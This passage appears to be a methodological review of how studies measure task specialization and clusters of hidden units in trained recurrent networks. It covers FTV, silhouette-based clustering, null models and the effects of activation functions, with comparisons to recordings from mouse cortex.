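Units 1 and 2 have the same FTVs because any factor common to both variances cancels. For the same reason, Battista and colleagues would have got the same FTVs from raw variances as from the normalized ones they used. Scaling whole tasks, however, can change the FTVs. For example, dividing each task's variances by that task's maximum changes unit 4's FTV(A, C) from 0.14 to −0.2.

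FTV depends only on the ratio of the two variances, but not in a straight line:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}\right)$$

An FTV of 0.5 means a ratio of 3 to 1. A ratio of 10 to 1 gives 0.82, and 1,000 to 1 gives 0.998, so large differences in ratio barely change the FTV near the ends of the scale. As with normalized profiles, a smooth spread of ratios can therefore produce two peaks.

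This limits what one can conclude from summary figures. For Anti and DM 1, Saha and colleagues found that 74% of the units in their softplus networks were specialized for one task, and the mean absolute FTV was 0.74. If a unit counts as specialized when its FTV is above 0.5 or below −0.5, the single round cloud from earlier gives 74% and 0.69. With a spread of a factor of two instead of ten, a single cloud gives 26% and 0.34, close to the 30% and 0.39 they found in tanh networks. The real networks may well contain distinct groups, but these figures alone aren't enough to tell such groups from one cloud with a wide spread. A histogram of the log ratio would be more informative, because a single cloud would produce one peak.

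FTV is also unreliable for units that are nearly silent in both tasks. A unit with variances of 0.0001 and 0.00001 has an FTV of 0.82, no matter how active it is in other tasks. The 2019 team included only units that were active in at least one of the two tasks, but they defined activity by the variance "across tasks", so it is unclear whether they summed the variance over the pair or over all 20 tasks. For pairwise comparisons, the threshold should apply to the pair.

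### Five relationships between tasks

With 20 tasks there are 190 pairs, and each pair has its own distribution of FTVs across units. The 2019 team informally sorted the shapes into five types:

| Relationship | Example | FTV distribution | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Anti and DM 1 | Two peaks, one at each end, with few units between | Mostly separate units |
| Inclusive | DM 1 and Dly DM 1 | Strongly skewed toward Dly DM 1 | The units for DM 1 also take part in Dly DM 1 |
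| Mixed | DM 1 and Ctx DM 1 | One broad peak around zero | Overlapping units, with varied preferences |
| Disjoint-equal | Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 | Three peaks, at both ends and at zero | A private group for each task and a shared group |
| Disjoint-mixed | DMC and DNMC | Many units at the ends, the rest spread between | Private units for each task, plus units with varied preferences |

The inclusive example makes intuitive sense, because Dly DM 1 adds a memory demand to the comparison in DM 1. Every unit selective in DM 1 was also selective in Dly DM 1, although these units may do different things in the two tasks.

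The FTV distributions for the example pairs had similar shapes across 20 separately trained networks. To test whether these shapes depended on individual units, the 2019 team multiplied the activities by a random rotation matrix, which mixes the units but preserves the geometry of the population activity. The distributions changed clearly. This is good evidence that the network's preferences line up with its individual units more than expected by chance, but it does not show that the preferences fall into distinct groups, since mixing would probably also flatten preferences that formed a single wide cloud.

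#### Tasks that drive all units harder

The ends of these distributions are more trustworthy than the middle. Quadrupling task A's variances, as in the earlier example of a wider stimulus range, changes an FTV(A, B) of 0 to 0.6, but values of exactly +1 and −1 don't change because one of the two variances is zero. A difference in drive therefore can't easily explain the absence of units selective only for DM 1. A middle peak shifts much more easily, so labels such as "equal" depend more on the choice of test stimuli.

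The choice may matter in a case reported by Sikarwar and Zhang. In their spatial coordination task, cells in a 10 × 10 grid are highlighted in sequence, and the network judges whether the completed pattern is symmetric. In their spatial task switching task, a marker appears in one of four positions, and a cue indicates whether the network should judge left against right or top against bottom. Most hidden units had an FTV near 1 in favor of spatial coordination, which Sikarwar and Zhang interpret as selectivity for that task.

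The preference could instead arise because the inputs vary more in spatial coordination. If this made every unit's variance 20 times as large in that task, a unit with no preference of its own would have an FTV of 0.90. Recomputing the FTVs after scaling each task would show how much of the preference remains.

Battista and colleagues' tasks also differ in how much their inputs vary. In the standard task, only the quantities of two goods change from trial to trial, while in the ternary task the quantities and probabilities of three goods change. Across pairs of tasks, they found distributions resembling the disjoint and inclusive types. They describe the inclusive type as having a large peak at zero and a smaller one at an end, whereas the 2019 version describes it as strongly skewed. The types have no numerical boundaries, so two studies can use the same label for somewhat different shapes.

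#### Selecting units by FTV

The 2019 team also used FTV to pick out groups of units for closer study. For Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2, they defined one group for each task and a third for units involved in both. The methods section gives the cutoffs as FTVs above 0.9, below 0.1, and between 0.4 and 0.6. These cutoffs don't suit a scale from −1 to +1, where a unit that varies equally in both tasks has an FTV of 0 and would fall into the group for Ctx DM 2.

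The corresponding plot has an axis from 0 to 1, so the cutoffs almost certainly refer to the fraction of variance in Ctx DM 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)+\mathrm{TV}_i(B)} = \frac{1+\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B)}{2}$$

In terms of FTV, the three groups are units above 0.8, units below −0.8, and units between −0.2 and 0.2. The groups exclude units that fall between these ranges, so they look more clearly separated than they would in the full distribution.

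Pairwise distributions also don't identify individual units. Suppose tasks A and B share a group of units, and so do A and C. Both histograms could have a peak at zero whether the two groups are the same or entirely different. Distinguishing these cases requires each unit's full profile across all the tasks.

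## Choosing the clustering method and the number of clusters

A clustering algorithm uses the full profiles to treat each hidden unit of the 2019 network as a point in a 20-dimensional space. Researchers have to choose the number of groups, and the usual rule for doing so returns at least two for any network.

### K-means

The 2019 version uses k-means, in which the analyst fixes the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. The algorithm then works as follows:

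1. Pick *k* starting centers, for example the profiles of *k* random units.
2. Assign each unit to the nearest center.
3. Move each center to the average profile of its units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unit changes cluster.

For example, five units might have normalized profiles (1, *x*) in two tasks, where *x* is 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. If the centers start at *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.3, the first two units go to the first center and the other three to the second. The centers then move to 0.05 and 0.7. The unit at 0.3 is now closer to the first center, so it switches. The centers move to 0.13 and 0.9, and no more units switch.

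K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance between units and their cluster centers. This total doesn't help in choosing *k*, because the lowest achievable total falls with every extra center and reaches zero when each unit has its own. The result can also depend on the starting centers, so most software runs the algorithm from several starts and keeps the result with the lowest total.

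Squaring the distances strengthens the tendency of maximum normalization to separate units by how many tasks they take part in. With 20 tasks, a specialist is about three times as far from a generalist as from another specialist, but the squared distance is almost ten times as large. When *k* is small, k-means is therefore strongly biased toward separating broad units from narrow ones before it separates, for example, Anti units from memory units.

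### The silhouette score

To compare different values of *k*, the 2019 team used the silhouette score. For unit *i*, let *a* be its average distance to the other units in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the units in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A unit at a distance of 0.2 from its own cluster and 0.5 from the nearest other cluster scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. If the two distances were swapped, it would score −0.6, which suggests that it is in the wrong cluster. A unit halfway between two clusters scores about 0. The whole clustering's score is the average over all units.

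The 2019 team ran k-means for every *k* from 2 to 30 and kept the *k* with the highest average score. In the paper's text, their example network has "about 15" clusters, but the figure that maps the same network numbers them from 1 to 12. The rule picks one whole number per run, so "about" may cover several runs or several networks. The published map and lesions use 12 clusters, and "about 15" is too approximate to quote as a precise result.

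### Why the rule always finds clusters

The silhouette score is calculated using each unit's distance to the nearest other cluster, so it is undefined for *k* = 1. The best-scoring *k* is therefore always at least 2, even if the units have no separate groups.

One might hope that the score itself would give this away by being low. It need not be. Suppose the units are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no gaps, and k-means cuts the line in half. For a unit at position *x* in the left half, the average distances to its own half and to the other half are

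$$a(x) = x^2 + (0.5 - x)^2, \qquad b(x) = 0.75 - x$$

A unit at 0.25 has *a* = 0.125 and *b* = 0.5, so it scores 0.75. A unit at the cut has *a* = *b* = 0.25 and scores 0. The right half mirrors the left, so the average over the whole line is

$$2\int_0^{0.5}\left(1 - \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}\right)dx = 2 - \tfrac{5}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.63$$

This is higher than the score of the unit in the worked example, even though the line has no clusters. Sum-normalized profiles for two tasks lie on such a line. With maximum normalization, points spread evenly along the two edges and split at the corner still score about 0.53.

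The same line shows how weakly the score can depend on *k*. Cutting it into *k* equal pieces gives an average score of about 0.517 + 0.219/*k*, which is 0.59 for three pieces, 0.57 for four and 0.52 for thirty. The rule would choose 2 here, but only by a small margin, and a slightly uneven spread could move the maximum to another *k*. The scores for larger values of *k* are nearly equal. Plotting the score for every *k* is therefore more informative than reporting only the *k* with the highest score.

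A cloud of points with no clusters usually scores below 0.63 in higher dimensions, so 0.63 is not a general threshold. The score has to be compared with the score of similar data without clusters.

The limits of the search also affect the counts. When the 2019 team varied the design of their networks, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, which were also the smallest and largest numbers the search allowed. A count of 2 could therefore mean two clusters or none, and a count of 30 could mean 30 or more.

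### What a t-SNE picture can show

Papers in this area often display the clusters on a two-dimensional map made with t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding (t-SNE). The method turns the distances from each unit to the others into probabilities, which are high for close neighbors and almost zero for all other units. It then moves points on the map until their neighbor probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible.

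T-SNE sets the scale for "close" separately for each unit, so that every unit has roughly the same effective number of neighbors. This number is called the perplexity, and it was 30 in the 2019 version. Because the scale varies, a dense patch and a sparse patch can look alike on the map. The method also places moderately distant points much farther apart than they were, which can open gaps in a continuous spread. The sizes of the islands on the map and the distances between them are therefore weak evidence about the profiles.

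The 2019 team colored each unit on their map by its k-means cluster. The colors form neat patches, but this is weak evidence that the clusters are real, because k-means and t-SNE both used the same profiles and both keep close neighbors together. Points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, yet they would also form neat patches if the line were cut into pieces and each piece colored. A fairer test would be to make a second map, with the same settings, from artificial profiles that have no clusters, and see whether islands appear there too.

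Sikarwar and Zhang gave t-SNE a larger role. They grouped the 256 hidden units of a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network with learned gates, into 8 clusters. They used t-SNE to project each unit's ten normalized task variances to two dimensions, then identified the clusters and chose the number with the highest silhouette score. It is unclear from their description whether they clustered the two-dimensional projections or the original variances. If they clustered the projections, the score partly measured gaps that t-SNE had created.

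### Cutting a tree of units

Hierarchical clustering postpones the choice of *k*. Each unit starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters that are most alike until only one remains. The merges form a tree, or dendrogram, and cutting the tree at some height gives a set of clusters.

Driscoll and colleagues used Ward's method, which merges the pair that least increases the total squared distance to the cluster centers. For clusters *A* and *B* with *n* units each and centers **c**, the increase is

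$$\Delta = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert \mathbf{c}_A - \mathbf{c}_B \rVert^2$$

In Ward's method, merging two single units 0.2 apart adds 0.02 to the total squared distance between units and their cluster centers. Merging two clusters of ten units whose centers are 0.2 apart adds 0.2, ten times as much. Ward's method and k-means are both designed to keep this total small, and both tend to produce compact groups, but Ward's method never undoes a merge.

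They preferred a tree because the computations in their network seemed nested. The first branch separated stimulus computations from response computations, and later branches separated subtler differences, such as responding toward a stimulus or away from it. They also avoided t-SNE because they found it hard to interpret. If the structure really is nested, there may be no single correct number of clusters.

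Lesioning a cluster requires a definite list of its units. Driscoll and colleagues tried 3 to 40 clusters, cut the hierarchical clustering tree at the number with the highest silhouette score, and labeled the resulting clusters from a to z. The network had 128 units, so if they used all 26 letters, the clusters averaged about five units each.

They call the resulting threshold "arbitrary", and their lesion experiments support that description. They silenced clusters t and u together to remove the memory of a category, and clusters a and b together to remove the memory of a direction. Merging these pairs was reasonable because they were neighbors on the tree, but the best-scoring cut did not always match the groups that seemed to serve a function. Choosing merges after seeing the lesion results can also make the groups look more functional than they are, so it is better to fix the merges first.

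#### Counts from 84 tasks

Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, applied hierarchical clustering to much larger networks. They extended the 20 cognitive tasks to 84, adding versions in which the response depends on the length of the delay or drifts steadily around the circle. They scored every possible cut of the tree and kept the best, so their search had no upper limit, such as 30, on the number of clusters.

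A plain recurrent network with 2,500 hidden units had 33 clusters. A second network had 24, with the same number of units arranged on a 50 × 50 grid and connections only between units at most 10 grid steps apart. Each count comes from a single network, so the difference doesn't establish that short-range wiring leads to fewer clusters. Cutting the evenly filled line into 24 pieces instead of 33 changes the silhouette score by less than 0.003. Unless the score has a clear peak, a difference of nine clusters could easily come from a different random start.

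The same profiles can also give quite different numbers of groups depending on the rule for merging clusters. Some rules join clusters according to their closest pair of units, which tends to produce long chains, while Ward's method produces compact groups. Khona and colleagues don't say which rule they used.

| Source | Network | Tasks | Choice of number | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 version | 256 softplus units | 20 | K-means, best score from 2 to 30 | "About 15" in the text, 12 in the figure |
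| Driscoll and colleagues | 128 softplus units | 15 | Ward's method, best score from 3 to 40 | Labeled a to z |
| Khona and colleagues | 2,500 units, plain | 84 | Tree, best score over all cuts | 33 |
| Khona and colleagues | 2,500 units, short-range connections | 84 | Tree, best score over all cuts | 24 |
| Sikarwar and Zhang | LSTM with 256 units | 10 | Best score, with t-SNE | 8 |

These counts cannot be used to compare how modular the networks are, because the studies differ in the number of tasks, the number of units, the clustering algorithm and the range of cluster numbers searched. Driscoll and colleagues also gave each task several entries, one per task period.

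#### A rule that can return one group

Other rules for choosing the number of clusters allow for a single group. *Sparse high-dimensional decomposition of non-primary auditory cortical receptive fields* used one such rule to group neurons by the sounds they respond to. The method treats neurons as points in a graph and links them according to their similarity. If the graph consisted of *c* disconnected pieces, its graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the graph, would have exactly *c* zero eigenvalues. If the pieces are weakly linked, *c* of the eigenvalues are small instead. A graph that can't be divided into weakly linked pieces has only one small eigenvalue, which corresponds to one group.

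Researchers still have to decide what counts as a small cluster. The analysis of auditory neurons found six clusters, but only three had at least ten neurons. The other three had at most six, and the researchers left them out of further comparisons. Cluster sizes also matter for hidden units, because finding six sizable clusters is different from finding three and a few leftover units.

### Null models for hidden units

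A null hypothesis is an assumption that a test is designed to reject. "There are no clusters" is too vague to test, since data can lack clusters in many ways. Each check below tests a different, more specific null hypothesis.

#### Untrained and unconnected networks

The simplest check is to run the whole procedure on the network before training. This tests the null hypothesis that the groups come from the network's design, its random starting weights and the inputs, rather than from learning. Some grouping is likely even without training, because several tasks have almost the same stimuli.

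Driscoll and colleagues computed how strongly each pair of task periods was correlated across units in each network, then compared these correlations between networks. Trained networks resembled one another more than untrained networks resembled trained ones, which is good evidence that training produces the similarities between task periods. However, this comparison tests how the tasks are related, which can be the same whether or not the units fall into separate groups.

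In a more revealing control, Khona and colleagues trained a network on the original 20 tasks with each hidden unit connected only to itself. The network learned all 20 tasks, and its units still formed 12 clusters, as many as in the 2019 figure. This result is consistent with the null hypothesis that the clusters need no interaction between hidden units.

The clusters in this network were traced to its input weights. Related tasks had similar weights from their rule inputs to the hidden units, so they activated the same units. The clusters came from learning, and comparison with an untrained network would not have ruled them out, but they cannot be circuits of cooperating units. For the 20 tasks, finding a dozen clusters in an ordinary recurrent network is therefore no evidence that its recurrent connections produced them.

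#### Shuffled profiles

Another option is to keep the numbers and scramble their arrangement. There are two main ways to do this:

- **Shuffle each task's variances across units.** The null hypothesis is that a unit's involvement in one task is unrelated to its involvement in any other.
- **Shuffle each unit's variances across tasks.** The null hypothesis is that units may be broad or narrow, but have no shared preference for particular tasks.

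In both cases, one repeats the clustering on many shuffled versions of the data and counts how often they score as high as the original. The shuffle across units has to come before normalization, because shuffling normalized entries would leave some units without an entry equal to 1.

Both null hypotheses are too easy to reject. Go and Dly Go share stimuli and responses, so a unit that varies in one usually varies in the other. That correlation alone makes the real profiles differ from the shuffled ones, even if the units form a single elongated cloud. A low *p*-value here therefore means only that the tasks are related, which we already knew from their design.

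These shuffles are different from those used to test single units. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) measured how much information each unit's activity carried about the task variables and compared it with the information in 10,000 versions of the activity shuffled in time. The null hypothesis there is that one unit's activity is unrelated to the task, so every unit could pass the test even if the population had no groups. The study then sorted units by comparing them with ideal templates, such as "active in both contexts" or "silent". This is a sensible way to describe units, but it can't show that they form groups on their own, because the templates define the groups.

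#### The gap statistic

The gap statistic compares the clusters with those in artificial data that fill the same range evenly. Let *W<sub>k</sub>* be the total squared distance to the centers with *k* clusters. Then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \big\langle \log W_k^{\text{even}} \big\rangle - \log W_k$$

where the average runs over many artificial data sets. The usual choice is the smallest *k* whose gap is at least as large as that of *k* + 1, minus a margin for sampling error. Since *W*<sub>1</sub> exists, the answer can be 1. The null hypothesis is that the units come from one even cloud.

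Cutting the evenly filled line in half divides the total squared distance by 4. The total for the artificial data falls by the same factor, so the gap stays at zero and the gap statistic gives one cluster. If instead half of the units were within 0.1 of one end of the line and half within 0.1 of the other, two centers would divide the total by 244, and the gap would rise by ln 244 − ln 4, or about 4.1. The gap statistic therefore distinguishes the two cases, whereas the silhouette rule returns 2 for both.

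With 20 tasks, suitable artificial data are difficult to choose. Every normalized profile has an entry of exactly 1, but points scattered evenly through a 20-dimensional box almost never do. The test might therefore reject the evenly scattered data because of the normalization rather than any clustering. To avoid this, the artificial profiles have to be normalized in the same way as the real ones.

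### Tests for non-random selectivity

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with recorded neurons, and some of their tests don't require choosing *k*. One test, PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity), represents each neuron's selectivity as a vector in a space with one axis per variable. It measures the angles between each vector and its nearest neighbors, then compares them with the angles expected under the null hypothesis that all directions are equally likely. If the measured angles are smaller, the vectors are concentrated in certain directions.

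That null hypothesis also fails when neurons respond more strongly to one variable than to others, since the arrows then crowd toward one axis. A later version, ePAIRS, draws its random arrows from an elliptical cloud with the same variances and correlations as the data. Its null hypothesis, that the selectivities come from a single cloud of this kind, is harder to reject and more relevant to clusters.

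Neither test suits raw task variances, because variances are never negative. In 20 dimensions, only about one random direction in a million has no negative entries. All task-variance profiles lie in that small part of the space, so PAIRS would indicate strong "structure" in any network.

Rejecting randomness doesn't imply specialized groups either. *INTENSE* (2026) examined neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and found that the share selective for several variables was higher than expected in all 16 paired comparisons (*p* = 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>). Selectivity was therefore non-random, but more mixed than expected. Some of the mixing could be an artifact, so the paper also simulated neurons that were truly selective for only one variable and measured how often the analysis assigned them two or more.

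### Few clusters in the mouse cortex

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive recent test of this kind in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. They used public recordings from mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen. These covered 13,733 neurons in 43 regions of the cortex, an average of about 320 per region, which is similar to the number of hidden units in many trained networks.

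For each neuron, they fitted a model that predicts its activity from eight variables: the side and contrast of the image, the choice, the outcome, the wheel's speed, whisker movement, licking, and whether images were currently more common on the left or the right. They then added up each variable's influence over the trial to give the neuron a profile of eight numbers. They left out neurons whose activity the model barely predicted, and the results held for different cutoffs.

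The test itself took the silhouette score as its starting point:

1. Cluster the profiles with k-means and compute the silhouette score.
2. Generate the same number of artificial profiles from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance.
3. Cluster and score the artificial profiles in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the real score with the artificial ones.

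The null hypothesis is that a region's neurons form one cloud, possibly stretched and tilted. Posani and colleagues compared the neurons in each region with artificial ones drawn from such a cloud, and could reject the null hypothesis only in a few primary sensory areas. When they pooled neurons from several regions, they did find clusters, which reflected the large-scale organization of the cortex.

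In every region, including those without clusters, a linear readout could separate the experimental conditions for more than 90% of the possible ways to divide them into two classes. A lack of clusters therefore does not indicate that a population does less.

Neuroscientists had disagreed about this for years. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* mentions earlier reports of distinct types of neurons in the rat prefrontal cortex, tuned to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, who worked on the mouse analysis, argues that single-electrode studies tend to miss quieter neurons with broader responses. The mouse study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 under a slightly different title (Zuckerman Institute, 2026).

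The result may not apply to trained networks, for two reasons. Noise in the recordings could hide real groups, a problem that noise-free hidden units don't have. More importantly, the mice performed only one task. Their neurons' profiles describe which variables each neuron responds to, whereas a task-variance profile describes which tasks a unit takes part in. Neurons that show no groups within one task could still form groups across twenty. Stefano Fusi, another of the researchers, told the Zuckerman Institute that the team would like to find out whether neurons become more specialized or more general depending on the task.

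The test is still a good model for work on hidden units, with one change. A Gaussian cloud fitted to the raw variances would include negative values, so it is better to fit it to their logarithms. One could draw artificial units from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the log variances, convert them back to variances, normalize them, and then run k-means. The null hypothesis would be that the units form a single cloud before normalization. This would address the worry that dividing by the maximum pushes a continuous spread toward the edges. ReLU units need extra care because many of their variances are exactly zero, which a Gaussian cloud cannot reproduce.

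### Stability

The remaining checks test whether the same clusters come back when something incidental changes. A common measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of units that are together in both clusterings or apart in both, and corrects for chance. Identical clusterings score 1, and random ones with the same cluster sizes score 0 on average. If two clusterings each split 100 units into halves and disagree about ten units, five in each direction, the index is 0.64.

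Running k-means and Ward's method on the same profiles is quick, and the index applies directly. But both methods favor compact groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the grouping than agreement between either one and a method that works differently, such as one based on the graph Laplacian.

To test whether the clusters hold across stimuli, one can compute the profiles from half of the stimulus conditions, cluster them, and repeat with the other half. Without internal noise, two random halves will give almost the same profiles, so the test is weak. It is stricter if the two halves cover different stimulus ranges.

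Networks trained from different random seeds have no unit-to-unit correspondence, so the index can't compare their clusters. Instead, one can match each cluster's average profile to the most similar one in the other network and measure how close the two are. The null hypothesis is that these matches are no closer than matches between clusters of randomly grouped units.

The 2019 team say their main findings were robust across separately trained networks. Driscoll and colleagues, who analyzed three to five networks per setting, say their clusters were robust to the clustering method. Such claims would be easier to judge with an index or a matching score.

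Clusters can also be stable when the data contain no separate groups, and repeating the clustering more times won't reveal the problem. If units are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two clusters will split them near the middle every time, and only the few units close to the split will change groups. Agreement will be high even though there is no gap between the groups.

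## Which networks form clusters of units

The silhouette rule returns at least two clusters for any network, so the count from a single network means little. Comparing counts across many networks is more useful. If the tasks, the number of units and the search range stay the same, a large difference in counts between two sets of networks probably comes from their design or training.

### The comparison of 256 networks

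The 2019 team trained 256 networks on the 20 tasks, one for each combination of five design choices:

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Activation function | Softplus, ReLU, tanh, rectified tanh |
| Architecture | Plain recurrent, gated |
| Starting recurrent weights | Scaled identity matrix, random orthogonal matrix |
| Penalty on weights | 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 |
| Penalty on activity | 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 |

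Rectified tanh is tanh with its negative values set to zero. Both penalties are L1 penalties, which grow with the absolute size of the weights or activities.

The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30 and depended most on the activation function. More than 80% of the softplus and ReLU networks had more than five clusters, while about 80% of the tanh and rectified-tanh networks had only two. The other four choices had much smaller effects. The 2019 team did not settle why the activation functions differed.

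Comparing tasks in pairs gives the same result and doesn't require choosing a number of clusters. Softplus networks use mostly separate units for Anti and DM 1. In gated tanh networks, however, the FTV distribution for this pair typically has a single narrow peak near zero, so most units take part about equally in both tasks.

However, activation function is seriously confounded with gating, because none of the 64 plain networks with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks. Every tanh and rectified-tanh network in the counts is therefore gated, while the softplus and ReLU networks include both gated and plain ones. Gated and plain networks with softplus or ReLU had broadly similar counts, so gates alone don't prevent clusters, but they might in combination with tanh.

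A gated network multiplies each hidden unit's activity by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate, before passing it to the other hidden units. Task variance uses the activity before the gate, so it could miss some specialization. If the rule input opens a unit's gate in task A and closes it in task B, the unit influences other hidden units only in A. Its activity could still vary equally in both tasks, which would give it an FTV of 0.

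### Plain tanh networks

Driscoll and colleagues managed to train plain tanh networks on 15 tasks. They started these networks with larger recurrent weights than the others and used a learning rate as low as 0.0001, a tenth of the usual rate. They then compared 48 combinations of design choices, with three networks for each.

They measured sparsity instead of counting clusters. Sparsity is the fraction of entries in the table of variances that fall below 15% of the unit's maximum. A unit with normalized variances of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 has two such entries out of four, so its sparsity is 0.5. Networks with softplus or rectified tanh had sparse tables but tanh networks did not, so gates alone do not explain why tanh networks lack specialized units.

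Rectified tanh is harder to classify because it gave sparse tables here but mostly two clusters in 2019. Both results can be right, because sparsity measures how narrow the profiles are, and narrow profiles can overlap in so many ways that no clear groups form. Driscoll and colleagues also used one entry per task period, which increases sparsity on its own, since a unit that is active only in memory periods gets low entries everywhere else. In addition, all the rectified-tanh networks counted in 2019 were gated.

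### Negative activity or an upper limit

Unlike softplus, tanh allows negative activity and has an upper limit. The 2019 team emphasized the limit and concluded that clusters tend to form with "non-saturating" functions. Later results suggest that whether activity can be negative matters more.

Tolmachev and Engel (2025) compared the activation functions ReLU, tanh and sigmoid in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*. Sigmoid turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1, so it has an upper limit but no negative values. For each function, they trained 100 networks with unrestricted connections and 100 in which each unit had to be either excitatory or inhibitory, then analyzed the best 50 of each. The main task was to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus, as in Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2.

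When Tolmachev and Engel plotted the units by selectivity, those of ReLU and sigmoid networks formed a cross, while those of tanh networks formed one large central cloud with a few outliers. The units in the cross were spread continuously along its arms, so they favored particular directions without any gaps dividing them into groups.

| Function | Negative activity | Upper limit | 2019 comparison | Driscoll and colleagues | Tolmachev and Engel |
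|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | No | No | Mostly more than five clusters | Sparse | Not tested |
| ReLU | No | No | Mostly more than five clusters | Not tested | Similar to sigmoid |
| Rectified tanh | No | Yes | Mostly two clusters | Sparse | Not tested |
| Sigmoid | No | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Similar to ReLU |
| Tanh | Yes | Yes | Mostly two clusters | Not sparse | Different from both |

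Rectified tanh and sigmoid help separate the effect of limiting activity from the effect of allowing negative values, because they have a limit but no negative values. Two of the three results for them suggest that the sign matters rather than the limit. The table doesn't include a function that allows negative activity and has no limit, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of removing them. If the sign matters rather than the limit, networks with leaky ReLU should have few specialized units.

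The evidence from Tolmachev and Engel is indirect because they did not look for clusters across many tasks. Some of the difference in selectivity was already present in untrained networks with random weights, and training amplified it.

They also found that networks with different activation functions can solve the task differently. They fitted a much smaller network, a latent circuit, to the activity of the ten best networks of each type. In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context input inhibits the nodes that carry the irrelevant stimulus. In the tanh circuits, it pushes those nodes to their upper limit, where the stimulus can no longer change them. With the ReLU solution, the irrelevant stimulus began to affect the choice when the stimuli were stronger than any in training.

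Inhibition of this kind would produce specialized profiles. If the context input holds a ReLU unit at zero, the unit has no variance in that context, so its FTV is +1 or −1. Tanh networks suppressed the irrelevant stimulus less completely overall, and their activity settled into states that still depended on it. This is consistent with units that vary in both contexts.

### The energy cost of mixing two variables

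Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, use the penalty on activity to explain why sign matters. Suppose a network with two units, whose activities cannot be negative, has to represent two independent variables, *x* and *y*, each uniform between −1 and 1. The penalty is the units' mean squared activity.

If each unit represents one variable, the activities are *x* + 1 and *y* + 1, where 1 is the smallest shift that keeps them from being negative. The mean square of *x* and of *y* is 1/3, so each unit has a mean squared activity of 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and the total is 8/3, or about 2.67.

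Now suppose the units mix the variables at 45 degrees:

$$r_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2} + \sqrt2, \qquad r_2 = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2} + \sqrt2$$

The varying part of each unit still has a mean square of 1/3, but its lowest value is now −√2, when both terms are at their lowest, so the shift has to be √2. This raises each unit's mean square to 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, for a total of 14/3, or about 4.67. The total is 1.75 times what it was before, though the two units carry the same information.

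For a mixture at any angle θ, the total is

$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{8}{3} + 2\,\lvert \sin 2\theta \rvert$$

The cost rises steeply as soon as θ leaves zero, reaching 3.35 at 10 degrees, so there is pressure to remove even slight mixing.

Units that can be negative need no shift, and their total squared activity is 2/3 at every angle. Giving each variable its own unit therefore doesn't reduce squared activity in a tanh network. A penalty on absolute activity does depend on the angle. For these two variables, it is slightly lower for mixed units when activity can be negative (0.94 at 45 degrees, compared with 1 for separate units). With non-negative units, the penalty is 2 for separate units and 2.83 for mixed ones.

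The network can't avoid the activity penalty by making all its activities smaller, because the output weights would have to grow to compensate. The full theory also penalizes weights for this reason.

### Which combinations of values occur

The variables in the example were independent, and Whittington and colleagues proved in 2023 that separate units are best in that case. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found the exact condition under which separate units are best for any finite set of data. Their proof is for a linear network with non-negative units that must reproduce its input perfectly while minimizing the sum of its squared activities and squared weights.

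The condition comes from comparing shifts. Suppose two uncorrelated variables need shifts of *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> in separate units, and a unit that adds them needs a shift of *b*. Mixing is cheaper if

$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

If both variables can reach their minimum at the same time, *b* = *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>, and mixing is always worse. With *x* and *y* from the example, *b*² is 4 and the right-hand side is 2. But if *x* + *y* never falls below −1.2 in the data, *b*² is only 1.44 and mixing is better.

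Whether separate units are optimal depends on the smallest convex shape that contains every combination of *x* and *y* in the data. For two uncorrelated variables between −1 and 1, separate units are optimal if that shape encloses the circle of radius 1. The corners of the full square are 1.41 from the center, so all four can be trimmed by up to 0.41 before mixing the variables becomes better. For other data, the circle becomes an ellipse that depends on the variables' lowest values and correlations.

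Two strongly correlated variables can therefore still get separate units if their extreme combinations sometimes occur. In one experiment, Dorrell and colleagues removed a single data point at a corner, and the best representation changed from separate to mixed. This sensitivity is partly an artifact of requiring perfect reproduction. When they allowed small errors, the network ignored very rare combinations.

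They also tested the theory in recurrent ReLU networks with penalties on activity and weights. One network received pulses at two frequencies and had to produce one cosine wave at the difference of those frequencies and another at their sum. If one wave's frequency is exactly twice the other's, the faster wave peaks whenever the slower one is at its lowest, so the two are never at their lowest together. Units mixed the two waves in such cases and separated them when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, as the theory predicts. In another test, ReLU networks learned to reproduce the activity of randomly connected tanh networks. Removing the extreme combinations from that activity reduced specialization much more than adding correlations did.

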